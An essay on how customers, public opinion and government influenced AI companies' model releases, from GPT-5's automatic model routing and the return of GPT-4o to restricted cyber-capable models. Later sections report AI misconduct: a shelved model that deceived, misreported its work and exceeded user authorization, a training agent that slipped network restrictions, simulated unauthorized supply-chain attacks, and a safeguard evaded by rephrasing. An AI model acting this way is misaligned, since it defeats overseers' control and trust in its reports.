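OpenAI's staff use agents far more than its customers do. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of Codex, found that Codex use grew sharply in the first half of 2026 but remained much less common than ChatGPT use. The shift toward agents was smallest among individual users, larger in organizations and largest inside OpenAI, where employees have no limit on how much AI they use. This heavier use could be one reason insiders take talk of transformative AI more seriously than outsiders do, but people who join OpenAI probably believed in the technology before they had unlimited access to it.

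Better models would not necessarily make the public more worried. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, heavy users were less pessimistic about AI than people who hadn't used it in the past month, though people who like AI are also more likely to use it. To test this, researchers could give randomly chosen people access to the best agents for a year, then compare their expectations with those of similar people who had only the free version.

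### The gap between what models can do and what people try

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, has described a mismatch between what AI can already do and the shallow way most people and companies use it. OpenAI calls this gap the "capability overhang".

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* measures the gap by counting reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model produces while working through a problem before it answers. Harder questions usually need more of them. The typical "power user" used seven times as many as the typical user. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, this figure compares people above the 95th percentile with the median paying user. Including free users would probably have widened the gap.

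The figure shows that people use ChatGPT very differently, but it doesn't show who uses it well. A lawyer may get all she needs from a quick summary, while somebody else may use thousands of reasoning tokens on a puzzle. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objected that OpenAI treats heavier use of reasoning as higher productivity, and that OpenAI would benefit most from heavier use. The measure also doesn't show whether heavy users have thought about where AI is going.

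In August 2025 OpenAI reduced the gap by no longer relying on customers to choose the right model. ChatGPT users could previously pick a reasoning model from a menu, but few did. GPT-5, released that month, was designed to apply more reasoning automatically when a question needed it (9to5Mac, 2025). OpenAI also planned to release GPT-5 to almost everyone at once, whereas many earlier models had gone to the highest-paying customers first.

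Three days after GPT-5 launched, Sam Altman said that the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from less than 1 percent to 7 percent among free users, and from 7 to 24 percent among subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the $20 plan (quoted in Willison 2025). So on a given day before the launch, most of these paying customers had not been using the feature that mattered most for hard problems. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 with reasoning matched or outperformed experts in roughly half of the company's test cases, which came from more than 40 occupations.

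These are Altman's own numbers, from a week when many people were trying out a new product. They don't separate questions that ChatGPT sent to the reasoning model automatically from questions for which the user chose it. Even after the change, 93 percent of free users and 76 percent of Plus subscribers did not use a reasoning model on a given day.

Choosing a model for users automatically can improve their understanding of AI, because more of them see what a stronger model can do. It can also confuse them, because they may not know which model gave them a bad answer. On GPT-5's first day the switching system broke, and Altman said this made the model seem "way dumber". He promised to show users more clearly which model was answering.

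### The return of GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew several older models when it introduced GPT-5, and many customers were furious. Some had become attached to them, according to Fast Company South Africa's *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025). Customers most visibly missed GPT-4o. Dataconomy's *OpenAI now gives all GPT-5 users more reasoning power* (2025) reported complaints that the new model's replies were shorter and less engaging.

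OpenAI gave in the day after the launch. Altman said that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o, and that the company would watch how many did so before deciding how long to offer it (reproduced in Willison, 2025). He also doubled their GPT-5 message limits during the rollout. According to The Decoder, he later said OpenAI wanted to make GPT-5 "warmer".

This is the clearest case of customers changing what an AI company sells. They wanted a model whose company they enjoyed, complained publicly and got it back within days. The model they rejected was better at hard problems. Customers could join the complaint without having an opinion about extinction, unemployment or self-improving AI.

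It is reasonable to worry that people who depend on a chatbot for company may be easier to manipulate, which would make emotional attachment to AI one of the stakes. But the protesters wanted to keep that attachment, and the warmer model OpenAI promised would tend to strengthen it.

The episode shows how much power customers have when they care. If a similar number of subscribers had threatened to leave over an unsafe training run, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to listen. But subscribers would first have to hear about the training run, and it would not immediately make their chatbot worse.

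### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

Companies have also withheld products that customers might have wanted. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version. OpenAI said people might use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others or send spam. It released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model that November.

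Public or customer pressure can hardly explain this. Few people outside the field had heard of language models, and OpenAI had no chatbot to sell. OpenAI later explained that it also wanted to practice for more dangerous systems. Publicity may also have been a motive, because the company announced a new legal structure for raising capital about a month after GPT-2. That timing is suggestive, but it is equally consistent with sincere worry.

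Anthropic had many more customers by April 2026, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations. It said the model was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software that defenders needed time to repair them first. By then Americans had become more pessimistic about AI, and opposition to data centers had grown quickly. But people complained mainly about jobs, electricity and daily life, which restricting the model would not address.

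Limited computing power is a more plausible alternative explanation, since a large model is expensive to run and a company short of chips may prefer to offer it to only a few customers. The choice of large technology companies fits both explanations. Anthropic would have wanted them as security partners because they maintain much of the world's important software, but they can also afford high prices. Some critics see restricted releases as marketing, and the attention probably did help Anthropic.

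### When the government intervened

Two months later, on June 12, Anthropic said it would take its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline because the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using them. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, reportedly prompted the order when they told the White House that they could get Fable to reveal information about software weaknesses by rephrasing a question (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*).

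Anthropic called the weaknesses minor and said rival models could find the same ones without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability to find weaknesses a normal feature of any model built to write secure code. Chris Wysopal, who signed it, argued that removing such models would hurt defenders as well as attackers.

These executives probably understand AI's role in hacking better than almost any other customers, and they wanted fewer restrictions. This is some evidence against critics' claim that a better-informed public would demand caution, though the executives were judging only one ability of one model, and some work for companies that would profit from using the model.

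The order also gave other companies a reason to be careful. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Roytburg that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model, because a similar order could cost it billions in revenue. A company that restricts its own model may keep the government from withdrawing it entirely.

### GPT-6 Astra's cyber features

In early September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, the most serious in its safety framework. OpenAI said that the model, with the right tools and access, could find unknown weaknesses in secure systems and work out how to attack them without human help, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI still released the model but limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

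It had strong security reasons for doing so. The UK's AI Security Institute later found that Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations. These attacks tamper with software that others rely on, so a single successful one can affect thousands of organizations.

The public was also paying attention, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that July. But the restriction hurt OpenAI's business relatively little, since a customer who wants help with a spreadsheet won't notice that ChatGPT refuses to plan an attack. OpenAI could have made the same decision because it feared another government order or lawsuits from victims.

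Altman has said publicly that he opposes restricting access to AI except to prevent a catastrophe. Either he thought Astra's abilities were dangerous enough to count as an exception, or other considerations outweighed his principle, so his statements don't establish a single motive either.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was supposed to handle more complicated work with less human help. In internal tests, it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). It also went beyond what users had authorized without checking with them.

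Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off. The model had become less "lazy", meaning less likely to stop before finishing a difficult task. Suppose a customer asks an agent to repair a website, but the agent needs a password it doesn't have. A lazy agent gives up, a good one asks for the password, and one that is too persistent looks for a way around it. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that OpenAI would investigate what had gone wrong and keep refining the underlying model.

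OpenAI was under heavy pressure. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic that month, and Altman had joined Dario Amodei in calling for a slower pace. On September 25 OpenAI had disclosed that an agent in training, which was supposed to work offline, had got through a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The company's monitoring system flagged this after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI said the agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra, but three days after that disclosure, releasing a model that exceeded its instructions would have looked reckless.

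The announcement also came a day before OpenAI's developer conference, where the company has often presented new products. That was an awkward time to cancel a product, which makes a publicity stunt less likely. Still, OpenAI had a strong product to sell in the meantime, since GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old.

Even customers who dismiss the risk of extinction would have had reason to reject GPT-6.1 Astra, because they couldn't rely on an agent that exceeds its authority and misreports its work. OpenAI could therefore have shelved the model to protect sales or to reduce the risk of losing control of AI, and probably had both in mind. McKinsey's respondents had already said that concerns about security and risk kept them from using more agents. But no customer had used the model, so OpenAI was at most anticipating their complaints.

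### Which decisions audiences influenced

Customers clearly caused OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o. They also contributed to its decision to choose models for users automatically, though mainly through what they didn't know. If most users had already been picking a reasoning model for hard questions, OpenAI would have had less reason to choose for them. But sending easy questions to a model that is cheaper to run also saves computing power, and Altman was warning of a capacity shortage at the time.

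Customers were only part of the reason GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved, and they would have objected to its unreliability as an agent. The government caused the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The companies' own concern about misuse explains the timing and kind of restrictions on GPT-2, Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra's cyber features better than public opinion does, though none of the companies has published the internal discussions that could confirm this.

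Public fear may still have influenced the cyber restrictions. In October's ABC News poll, more people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems than of any other danger reported. But most also saw a high risk to jobs, and none of these restrictions was designed to protect them. If companies were mainly responding to public fear, we would expect them to have held something back to protect jobs too.
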